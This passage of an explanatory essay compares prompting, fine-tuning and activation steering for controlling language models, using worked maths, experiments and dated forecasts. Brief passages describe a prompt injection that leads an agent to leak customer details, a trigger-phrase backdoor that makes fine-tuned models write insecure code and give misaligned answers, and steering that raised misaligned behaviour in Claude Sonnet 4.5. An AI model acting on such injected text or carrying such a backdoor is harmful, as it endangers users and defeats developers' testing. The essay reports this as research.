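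$$\cos(d, v) = \frac{d \cdot v}{\|d\|}$$

This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The original differences score 0.99, 1 and 0.99. The imagined ones score 0.89, 1 and −0.32, so for the last message the vector points away from flattery. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better, and reversed less often, when the differences pointed in similar directions. They also found that vectors worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector's direction.

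Both checks use activations that the developer has already recorded, so they take almost no extra work. Fixing a bad result is harder. The researchers tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that continues this work, reports the same. If a model doesn't represent a behaviour as a single direction, rewording the training prompts probably won't create one.

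### Damage to other abilities

Even a steering vector that produces the intended behavior can make the rest of the reply worse. *A Sober Look* cites a study in which steering sometimes lowered the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving the model's pretraining compute would.

The October 2026 suite by Yang and colleagues is the broadest measurement so far. As well as relevance and fluency, it tests knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias, and whether the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. The researchers express the loss on each of 11 measures as a percentage of that measure's range, then average the percentages. On the 9B model, the average loss was 12% for A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods.

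An average like this depends on how much weight each measure gets. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method added more of the concept than the better prompt while doing less damage. In more than 99.8% of the sets drawn evenly from all the possibilities, no other method did both. The figure fell to between 89% and 92% when they concentrated the weight on a few measures. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore have reason to prefer another method.

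Steering also did more damage when the language changed. The researchers made each intervention with English examples, then tested it on the 2B model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
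| RePS vector | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Relevance is scored from 0 to 2, and the last column uses AxBench's overall score. The vectors added about as much of the concept in the new languages as in English, so a developer who checked only for the concept would miss the problem. If the broadband company had Spanish-speaking customers, it would need to test its vector in Spanish.

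Developers can limit the damage by using a trained vector, choosing the lowest strength that works and steering only the replies that need it. Small pushes occasionally improved scores on other tests. On the 2B model, some raised accuracy on general knowledge questions, but reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The improvement therefore came from the direction of the push, not just from disturbing the model slightly.

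### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that increasing a steering vector's strength does not always produce more of the same behaviour, contrary to what developers usually assume. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. In its usual form, it also holds that distance along a direction gives the concept's intensity and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

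Hewitt trained one vector $v$ together with four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $v$ at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt's experiments prove that vectors with these strange properties exist, but not that they are common. Hewitt searched for them, and one objection is that a vector made from real examples of flattery would be more natural. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and most published vectors seem to produce more of the same behaviour over a moderate range.

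The result matters most for products that adjust steering automatically. Goodfire's example of a chatbot that offers bigger discounts to angrier customers depends on the effect changing predictably with steering strength. A developer would have to test the chatbot at many strengths. They would also have to test every combination of vectors, since Turner and colleagues' early success in combining vectors doesn't guarantee that another pair will work together.

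### Which failures can a developer find and undo?

Ordinary prompting failures are the easiest to find because the prompt and the reply are both readable. An employee can see that the chatbot ignored a rule and try wording the rule more firmly. Prompt injection is harder to find because tests cover only the attacks somebody has thought of. Editing the prompt can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a customer's details to a stranger.

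Fine-tuning failures can stay hidden for longer. The company would naturally test its new chatbot on router questions, which it would answer well, and might never ask it about anything else. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared. These models gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present but less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so no realistic number of ordinary test questions would reliably have exposed the problem.

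A customer can easily undo its fine-tuning if it has kept the original model or stored its LoRA addition separately, but doing so removes the intended change along with the damage. A developer that finds a fault late in its own training may have to repeat weeks of work.

Steering is the quickest to undo, because setting $\alpha$ to zero immediately restores the original model for one customer or for all of them. Incoherent writing is easy to notice, but reversed effects are easy to miss because a vector can raise the average while making a third of cases slightly worse. To catch them, the developer has to compare each test reply with and without steering, and look at the distribution of changes as well as the mean.

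A prompt shouldn't be the only safeguard for secrets or payments in a system that reads text from strangers. Fine-tuning is a poor choice for a business that can't test the model on much more than the task it was trained for, or that hasn't checked its training examples. Steering alone is unsuitable when every reply must meet a requirement, such as including a legal notice. It suits the broadband company's problem with flattery better, because an occasional unwanted compliment does little harm.

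## Are the three methods really different?

Mathematically, the three methods overlap a great deal. A developer can store a steering vector in a model's weights, a small weight edit can work by steering the activations, and a prompt also acts by changing the activations at later tokens. Researchers have started to build methods that belong to two categories. Businesses will probably still need the distinction, because the methods differ in who can use them, how long a change lasts and how easily people can read the change.

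### How a weight edit can steer

Most of a model's calculations multiply a list of activations $a$ by a matrix $W$. Some models then add a fixed list of numbers $b$, called a *bias*. If the software adds a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to the result, the output is

$$Wa + b + \alpha v = Wa + (b + \alpha v)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. A developer could save $b + \alpha v$ as the bias in the model's file and get a steered model that needs no steering software. This model matches the original steering exactly only if that steering applies to every token. Many researchers steer only the reply, but the saved bias would also steer the prompt's tokens.

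Fine-tuning usually changes $W$ as well. The smallest LoRA addition has rank 1, which means that it is a column of numbers $v$ multiplied by a row of numbers $u^\top$. Its effect is

$$(W + vu^\top)\,a = Wa + (u \cdot a)\,v$$

where $u \cdot a$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The edit adds $v$ to the output, as steering does, but its strength $u \cdot a$ depends on the current activations.

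Take the broadband company's flattery vector, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $u = (-2, 1)$. Then

$$vu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -1.2 & 0.6 \\ -1.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the activations entering the layer are $(2, 1)$ when the chatbot is about to praise a customer and $(1, 2)$ when it is giving instructions:

| Moment in the reply | $a$ | Strength, $u \cdot a$ | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
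| About to praise | (2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | (−1.8, −2.4) |
| Giving instructions | (1, 2) | −2 + 2 = 0 | (0, 0) |

In the first row, the edit has the same effect as a steering vector with $\alpha = -3$. In the second row, it has no effect, whereas a constant vector would still add the same amount. A LoRA addition of rank $r$ works the same way with up to $r$ directions, each with its own strength.

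If $u \cdot a$ is nearly the same for every token, the edit becomes constant steering again. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports a case in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often gets stuck repeating its reasoning. Syed fine-tuned the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change would help most. These weights were concentrated on one nearly constant activation in each of the first three layers. The model has no bias terms, so editing those weights in effect gave it some. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model produced the same accuracy as editing only the weights on those activations.

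Prompts fit the same algebra. Suppose a prompt changes the activations entering a layer from $a$ to $a + \Delta a$. A rank-1 edit would have had the same effect on the unprompted activations:

$$W(a + \Delta a) = \left(W + \frac{W \Delta a \; a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right) a$$

This works because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) cites evidence from Dherin and colleagues that the implicit weight changes a prompt produces are effectively rank-1. But the edit in this formula depends on $a$ and $\Delta a$, which vary from token to token, so a developer would need a new edit for every token. A prompt supplies all these edits without anyone calculating them.

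### Do the methods respond alike when turned up?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering into one formula:

$$h' = (W + \alpha_1 \Delta W)\,a + (b + \alpha_2 \Delta b)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both the weights and the bias. LoRA normally changes only the weights, and steering changes only the bias. This account does not cover prompting.

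Almost any intervention in a network would fit some formula like this, so the more informative part of the paper is an experiment. The researchers trained all three kinds of change on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then varied the strength of each. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one that showed the desired concept and one that showed its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

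$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose the broadband chatbot gives a short plain reply a probability of 0.2 and a flattering one 0.6. Its preference for plainness is −1.1 and its utility is 1.4. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.02, preference rises to 2.7 but utility falls to −0.8. The plain reply is now 15 times as likely as the flattering one, but the probability of other text, which may be nonsense, has risen from 0.2 to 0.68.

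The curves for all three methods had similar shapes. Preference at first changed in proportion to the strength of the intervention, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no intervention and fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers can't process them well once an intervention pushes them outside it. On this view, too much fine-tuning and too much steering spoil a model's writing for the same reason.

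The result weakens one argument for steering. Turner and colleagues presented continuously adjustable strength as an advantage over prompting, but the strength of a LoRA addition can also be adjusted continuously. The methods may still differ in quality, because curves of the same shape can lose different amounts of utility for the same gain in preference. The utility measure is also crude. It counts only the two chosen answers, so a good reply in different words lowers the score as much as gibberish does.

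### Prompts as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) relate steering to prompting in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it holds a belief about which concept, such as a particular persona, fits the current conversation. In Bayesian reasoning, a belief depends on a *prior*, which is how likely something seemed at the start, and on the evidence since then. In their account, steering shifts the prior and the examples in a prompt supply evidence.

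The two effects add up on the scale of log odds. With the letters changed to match the earlier formulas, the account is

$$\log\frac{P(c)}{1 - P(c)} = s + k\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

$P(c)$ is the probability that the model behaves according to concept $c$, and $s$ is the log odds without steering or examples. $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $k$ is the effect of each unit of it. $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is their weight. When $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each extra example count for less than the last.

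The probability reaches 50% when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for $N$ gives the number of examples needed:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{s + k\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)}$$

For illustration, let $s = -8$, $k = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$:

| Steering strength | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 64 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 36 | 12% |
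| 2 | 16 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 88% |

In this case, steering at strength 2 replaces 48 of the 64 examples. The table also shows why behaviour can change abruptly. With 16 examples in the prompt, raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds another 38.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They used up to 128 examples and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out when fitting the constants. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over.

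The formula also helps to explain the overlap between prompting and steering in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2. For corrigibility, adding the separate effects of the prompt and steering in log odds predicts a combined score of 0.93, which matches the measured score. For survival instinct, the prediction is 0.77 and the measured score was 0.78, but for refusal the prediction of 0.97 was 0.05 too high. When the effects add up in log odds, the order in which we credit them doesn't matter. The prompt's causal share for corrigibility is 44% in either order, the same as its Shapley value.

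This is good evidence that steering and examples can substitute for each other in simple choices. But it covers little of what developers do with prompts, because Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, not the wording of instructions, and considered only concepts with two sides. Their formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and it fails at high steering strengths. On another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which Hewitt's experiments challenge.

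### Steering that imitates a prompt

If a prompt works by changing activations, a steering method could try to copy those changes. To measure them, *Steer Like the LLM* takes a reply that the model wrote under a prompt and runs it through the model again without the prompt. The difference between the activations with and without the prompt shows how much the prompt affected each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them equally at every token.

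The paper's method therefore varies the strength from token to token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

This closely resembles the rank-1 edit because the current activations set the strength in both, although here the strength can't change sign. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones, or the prompted replies become more probable. The developer can first discard replies in which the prompt failed, so steering may outperform the prompt it imitates.

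The paper reports that the best versions of its method compare favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona tests. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, A-PSR, the version that steers every layer, produced much less relevant replies than a good prompt did.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering an existing token could have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. In an attention head, each earlier token has a *key*, which affects how much weight the token gets, and a *value*, which is the information it contributes. Suppose the last token of a customer's message has a weight of 1 and a value of 4, and an added prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 0. The two tokens would have a total weight of 4 and contribute $1 \times 4 + 3 \times 0 = 4$. If steering instead gives the last token a weight of 4 and a value of 1, it has the same weight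 and contribution as the two tokens combined, so the head's output is the same.

Zhu and Zhu prove that such a steering vector exists if some change to the token's activations would alter its weight but not its value. The proof covers a single attention head with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that one vector can replace a prompt throughout a model. In their experiments, the match generally became less accurate as the prompt got longer, so a 400-token instruction would probably be much harder to copy than a single word.

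The theory led to *prefix steering*, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after that token or a few more. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often gave much of the control of steering the whole reply, with less damage to the model's general abilities. Its balance between control and damage was competitive with that of prompting and sometimes better. It also affected the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. The effect can outlast the steering because later tokens can still attend to the altered activations, and the first words of a reply influence the rest.

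However, stopping early could make steering less resistant to attacks. Steering did well against hostile users in the RePS tests, which applied it throughout the reply. If steering ends after one token, later text, including an attacker's, can influence the model more, so prefix steering would need its own tests against attacks.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation connects prompting with fine-tuning because it trains a prompt's effect into the weights. Suppose the instruction against compliments changes the probabilities of the first word being "What", "Yes" or "Ten" from 67%, 24% and 9% to 21%, 58% and 21%. Before training, the KL divergence between the prompted model and the unprompted copy is about 0.43. Training the copy reduces this towards zero, and "Yes" becomes its most likely first word even without the instruction.

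Distillation trains a model to imitate the prompted model, so there is no particular reason to expect the trained model to behave better. The company no longer pays to process the instruction, but it has to retrain the model whenever it wants to change the rule.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* combines elements of all three methods. It uses system prompts to make a model show a trait or its opposite, fine-tunes the model on the resulting replies, and obtains a vector of weight changes that, as in steering, represents the trait as a direction. Crediting the behaviour to any one of the three methods would therefore be arbitrary.

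### The dispute over weight-space programming

In November 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether one AI model had edited another's weights or steered it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without the usual training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Simple training algorithms now optimise neural networks' weights, but Takehi and colleagues forecast that language models will soon do this directly by reasoning about the weights.

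Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explained the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. From these it computed a difference-in-means vector $v$ for looping, scaled to length 1. In each of two layers, it then took 64 columns of a feed-forward matrix and changed each column $w_j$ to

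$$w_j' = w_j - 6\,(v \cdot w_j)\,v$$

A column that used to add 1 unit of the looping direction now adds −5 units. Every column changes by a multiple of $v$, so the edit to each layer has the form $vu^\top$. This edit pushes the model away from looping, with a strength that depends on the current activations.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering. They credited Astra with a clever choice of data, because its short made-up texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real attempts did. They then kept Astra's direction but trained the part that sets the strength, which improved the edit further. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for columns and strengths with calculations that took a few minutes. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's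 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

Critics also questioned how much the result showed about Astra's abilities. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks with at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited Qwen scores 44% to 52% with its thinking mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit removed an obstacle in Qwen but did not give it new mathematical skill.

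Syed added the missing comparison with ordinary training, which took between two and nine minutes on one GPU. When limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, Qwen scored 39.5% with Syed's edit and 6.7% with Astra's. When the limit was 32,768 tokens, it scored about 46% with Syed's edit and 52.1% with Astra's. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens used, so the two edits did not just duplicate each other.

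Wang and colleagues are right about how Astra's edit works, but it also changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the edited file gets the new behaviour without steering software. The edit would be hard to classify in a survey of deployment share, because it steers the model through changed weights, with no training and no intervention while the model runs.

The forecast by Takehi and colleagues has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Astra worked on a fault that Qwen's makers had already documented, and a skilled engineer could have done the same work. If such work becomes cheap, an AI model could choose between a prompt, a training run and a weight edit for each problem. The choice of method would then matter less to the person asking for the change, though each method would still have its own side effects.

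### Steering with single neurons

The dispute also draws attention to what the columns of a feed-forward matrix do. The layer's output is

$$Wa = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

Each $a_j$ is the activation of one *neuron*, and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A model already contains a huge number of these vectors, and the text it processes determines how strongly each one acts.

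Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at what activated them and what they added to the output. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. This approach needs no contrasting examples or extra training, so it could remove much of the preparation that steering requires. Trained steering methods usually work less well than a good prompt, so matching them doesn't by itself make steering as effective as prompting.

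Neurons may also make changes inside a model easier to read. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-weight Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

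Understanding a model's behaviour through its neurons may be harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear description, there are many more descriptions to combine in a large model.

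### What equivalence leaves unchanged

A business using a closed model can't take advantage of any of these equivalences, because it can send only text. The provider, however, could turn a customer's instruction into a steering vector or a LoRA addition. The customer couldn't tell that the provider was steering or fine-tuning the model instead of just prompting it.

How long a change lasts depends on where the developer stores it. Steering software can switch a vector on for one customer and off for the next. If the developer instead saves the same vector as a bias in the model file, it affects every conversation with that copy of the model until someone replaces the file.

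The methods also leave different records. Any employee can read "Do not compliment the customer" and see what the company wanted, even if the chatbot doesn't always comply. The same employee can learn nothing from a vector of 4,096 numbers without tests or interpretability tools. Researchers could explain Astra's edit because its structure was simple and Takehi and colleagues had published the full logs. Fine-tuning on a thousand replies usually leaves neither a simple structure nor full published logs, so an auditor would have to ask for the training data to find out what the company had intended.

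## What evidence would settle which method dominates?

A method could dominate in one sense of control but not in the others. A survey could settle which method has the largest deployment share, but causal share and precedence each need their own experiment.

No published study appears to have run either experiment with all three methods on a leading commercial model. Panickssery and colleagues combined prompts with steering on one Llama 2 model and fine-tuning with steering on another, but did not test all three together.

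### A fair experiment

Suppose researchers want to find the best way to make the broadband company's chatbot handle complaints. A realistic task might take 20 steps. The chatbot reads a complaint, looks up the account, checks the refund policy, issues the right credit and writes to the customer without flattery. A program then checks the account and a grader reads the messages. The chatbot succeeds only if the account and the messages are both satisfactory.

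This would meet several published requests for better tests. In their 2024 review, Braun and colleagues asked researchers to test steering in longer conversations and in agents, and to report any damage it did. They cite Pres and colleagues, who tested steering on free-form writing with standard measures and proper baselines, and found it less effective than earlier papers had reported. Ostermann and colleagues want tests that include unfamiliar subjects and conflicting goals.

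A comparison should include tasks that test broad qualities, such as tone, and tasks with exact requirements, because the choice of tasks could otherwise determine which method performs best. For example, *Steer Like the LLM* reports that prompting remained stronger on complex instructions, which its single-direction steering method could not fully represent.

The model should be as large as the ones businesses use. Outside researchers could run the experiment on the largest open-weight models, but only the developers of closed models could run it on those.

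Each method should have its own skilled team, with the same staff hours, practice tasks and number of trial runs. Each team should work with two amounts of data, perhaps 100 examples and 10,000. Steering doesn't always have the advantage when examples are scarce. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the steering method A-PSR and LoRA both needed more data than difference-in-means to approach their full effect. The larger set would test Greenblatt's forecast that steering adds little after extensive training.

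The teams must then fix their settings before the final test. For some of their tests, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same questions they scored, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results look too good. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, avoid the problem by choosing the strength once, on separate data. A steering method must then pass three tests at that strength:

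- *Control.* It changes the intended behaviour.
- *Utility.* The model keeps its general abilities.
- *Robustness.* The control survives changes to the prompt, such as a new role for the model, a translation or an encoded message.

In Ding and colleagues' hallucination test with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78, but changing the role in the prompt lowered it to 0.67. They compared only steering methods and used only multiple-choice questions. Researchers could apply the same three tests to prompts and fine-tuned models on long tasks.

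Side-effect measures should include tasks that the model already did well. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends this because a vector can raise a score just by making the model favour one answer label, and it also recommends plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering. These checks could have helped Google DeepMind's Gemini team test its suspicion that its vector had captured simple patterns in the answers instead of truthfulness.

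Researchers should publish their pass marks in advance so that they can't choose them to suit the results. The project archive for *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering, includes preregistrations, fixed pass marks and locked data.

Finally, the teams should repeat the experiment on the next version of the model, with limited time to adapt their work, and report how many hours each team needed. After one Gemini update, steering went from clearly ahead to slightly behind, so a win on a single version wouldn't establish that a method dominates.

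### Dividing the credit

To measure causal share, the researchers would test all eight combinations of prompting (P), customer fine-tuning (F) and steering (S). This is a $2 \times 2 \times 2$ *factorial experiment*, because each method is either on or off. Here are some invented results:

| Methods used | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| P | 70% |
| F | 75% |
| S | 55% |
| P and F | 85% |
| P and S | 72% |
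| F and S | 78% |
| All three | 86% |

Together, the methods add 46 percentage points. Testing each one alone would suggest gains of 30, 35 and 15 points, for a total of 80. Removing each one from the full system would suggest contributions of 8, 14 and 1, for a total of only 23. The general reason, according to *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), is that changing one component at a time can't separate its own effect from its interactions with the others.

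The Shapley value resolves this by adding the methods in every possible order, recording what each one contributes when it joins, and averaging:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods, $B$ is the set of methods already in place when method $i$ joins, and $v$ is the success rate. Three methods have $3! = 6$ orders:

| Order | P adds | F adds | S adds |
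|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, S | 30 | 15 | 1 |
| P, S, F | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| F, P, S | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| F, S, P | 8 | 35 | 3 |
| S, P, F | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| S, F, P | 8 | 23 | 15 |
| **Average** | **17.2** | **22.7** | **6.2** |

Every row totals 46, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. Fine-tuning therefore gets 49% of the credit, prompting 37% and steering 13%.

A company that already uses prompting and fine-tuning shouldn't rely on steering's 6.2 points, because steering adds 15 points to the untouched model but only 1 to a model with both a good prompt and fine-tuning. It should weigh that 1 point against the cost of steering. A company that uses only prompting should compare the 2 points it would gain from steering with the 15 it would gain from fine-tuning.

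The shares also depend on the scale. Fine-tuning's share rises from 49.3% to 50.3% when effects are measured in log odds instead of percentage points. If "dominates" means having more than half of the credit, fine-tuning dominates only on the log-odds scale. The researchers would have to choose the scale before seeing the results.

Small differences take a lot of data to measure. With 500 separate tasks for each combination, the margin of error on steering's final 1-point gain would be about 4.4 points either way. Reliably detecting a true 1-point gain would take about 19,000 tasks per combination, though using the same tasks for every combination should reduce that number.

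Interactions between methods can also make one look worse than it is. In Panickssery and colleagues' hallucination test on Llama 2 13B Chat, a prompt encouraging hallucination lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.52. With steering on, the same prompt raised it from 0.78 to 0.87. The test had only 50 questions, so the small fall may be noise, but testing the prompt alone would have made it look useless.

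*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows that a larger factorial experiment is practical. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: tools, memory, planning, structured reasoning and reflection. Over ten runs on a question-answering benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Tools had by far the largest Shapley value, and planning had a negative one.

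Liu's results also show why repetition matters. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run, well above the ten-run average. In single runs, adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 but raised the 70B model's by the same amount. Credit measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to credit on another.

To measure developer training's causal share too, researchers would have to start with the raw text predictor, add developer training as a fourth factor, and test all 16 combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* estimated the main effects of its four components from eight of their 16 combinations, but researchers would need all 16 to calculate exact Shapley values.

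The researchers would also have to decide what turning a method "off" means. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaced each missing agent module with a standard version. An experiment on prompting could use a basic system prompt in the same way, or no system prompt at all. Prompting would probably get less credit if the comparison already included a basic prompt.

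### Setting the methods against each other

Precedence needs a different experiment because methods that work well together may still differ in strength when they conflict. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, provide a good design, which they used for conflicts between system prompts and users. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose, and had a program check the replies. They tested four conditions:

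1. The system prompt contains one requirement, and nothing opposes it.
2. The user's message contains one requirement, and nothing opposes it.
3. The system prompt and the user's message contain opposite requirements.
4. The user's message contains both requirements.

They also swapped the requirements, in case a model simply preferred prose to JSON.

Without a conflict, all eight models met the requirements at least 94% of the time. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, so the differences came from which instruction they prioritized rather than from their ability to follow it. In the fourth condition, both conflicting requirements came from the user. Compared with that condition, Gemma 4 31B followed a requirement 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often.

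The same design could compare all three methods. Researchers could fine-tune a model to write JSON and prompt it to write prose, then swap the formats, and do the same for the other pairs of methods. Each method should first be adjusted to succeed about equally often on its own, perhaps 90% of the time. Otherwise, steering might prevail only because someone chose a larger multiplier.

The score must also exclude broken text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards obeying the system prompt. At one setting, the scoring program counted 27.6% of replies as obedient, although 98.3% were repetitive loops. A better vector raised obedience among genuine replies from 13.2% to 53.0%, but two of the eight test cases hardly improved. The researchers tried steering on only one model and four of the 41 conflicts.

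In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three coding models towards one programming language or library while the prompt asked for another. Steering often overrode the prompt, especially towards common choices such as Python and NumPy, but it was less reliable for rarer ones such as CuPy. An average over all the choices would hide this difference. The researchers had a model judge which language or library the code used, but that doesn't show whether the code worked.

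Conflicts over facts and conflicts over instructions need separate tests. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave models false statements that contradicted facts stored in their weights. Models trained to follow instructions rejected the short statements far more often than models trained only to predict text. Developer training can therefore make a model more likely to follow instructions and less likely to accept claims in a prompt.

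Precedence also varies widely between models. McCauley and colleagues found that overall compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across 32 model configurations. They also ran 365 scenarios without conflicts to check that the models could do the basic tasks. Tests of steering should cover the whole reply, because McKenzie and colleagues found that a model sometimes starts to follow a steering vector and then corrects itself. Tests should also use several steering strengths, because in Braun and colleagues' summarisation tests the advantage of combining steering with a prompt shrank as the steering got stronger.

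### Forecast questions with dates

Many of the forecasts made so far had no deadline or clear test. These questions turn the main disagreements into ones that people could score, counting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leading providers:

| Question | Deadline | Resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Will a leading provider offer steering to customers? | 31 December 2028 | Any paying business can alter the activations of a current general-purpose model, and the option lasts at least 90 days |
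| Will a leading provider disclose steering in a deployed general-purpose model? | 31 December 2028 | The provider states that it steered some customers' conversations, outside tests, over a period of at least 30 days |
| Will steering add to good prompting and extensive fine-tuning? | 31 December 2028 | A factorial experiment on a model with at least 100 billion weights finds a gain of at least 3 points on unseen long tasks, with a 95% confidence interval above zero, and the gain recurs on the next version |
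| Will steering still affect Anthropic's strongest models? | 31 December 2027 | A system card for a flagship model released in 2027 reports that steering changed the rate of some behaviour by at least 5 points |
| Will OpenAI reopen self-serve fine-tuning? | 31 December 2027 | A new customer can train a model released in 2027 without negotiating a contract |
| Will models learn from individual customers by changing weights? | 31 December 2029 | A leading provider sells a general-purpose model that, by default, updates separate weights for each customer at least weekly |

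The time limits exclude brief demonstrations, such as Golden Gate Claude, and abandoned plans, such as Anthropic's in June 2026. A control for warmth or brevity would count as steering only if the provider said it altered activations, since it could instead change a hidden prompt. The 8-point rise in misaligned behaviour that steering caused in Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have met the threshold in the fourth question.

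Two of the questions depend on someone publishing a test. If nobody does, both questions should resolve as "untested" rather than "no", because the absence of an experiment isn't evidence that steering failed.

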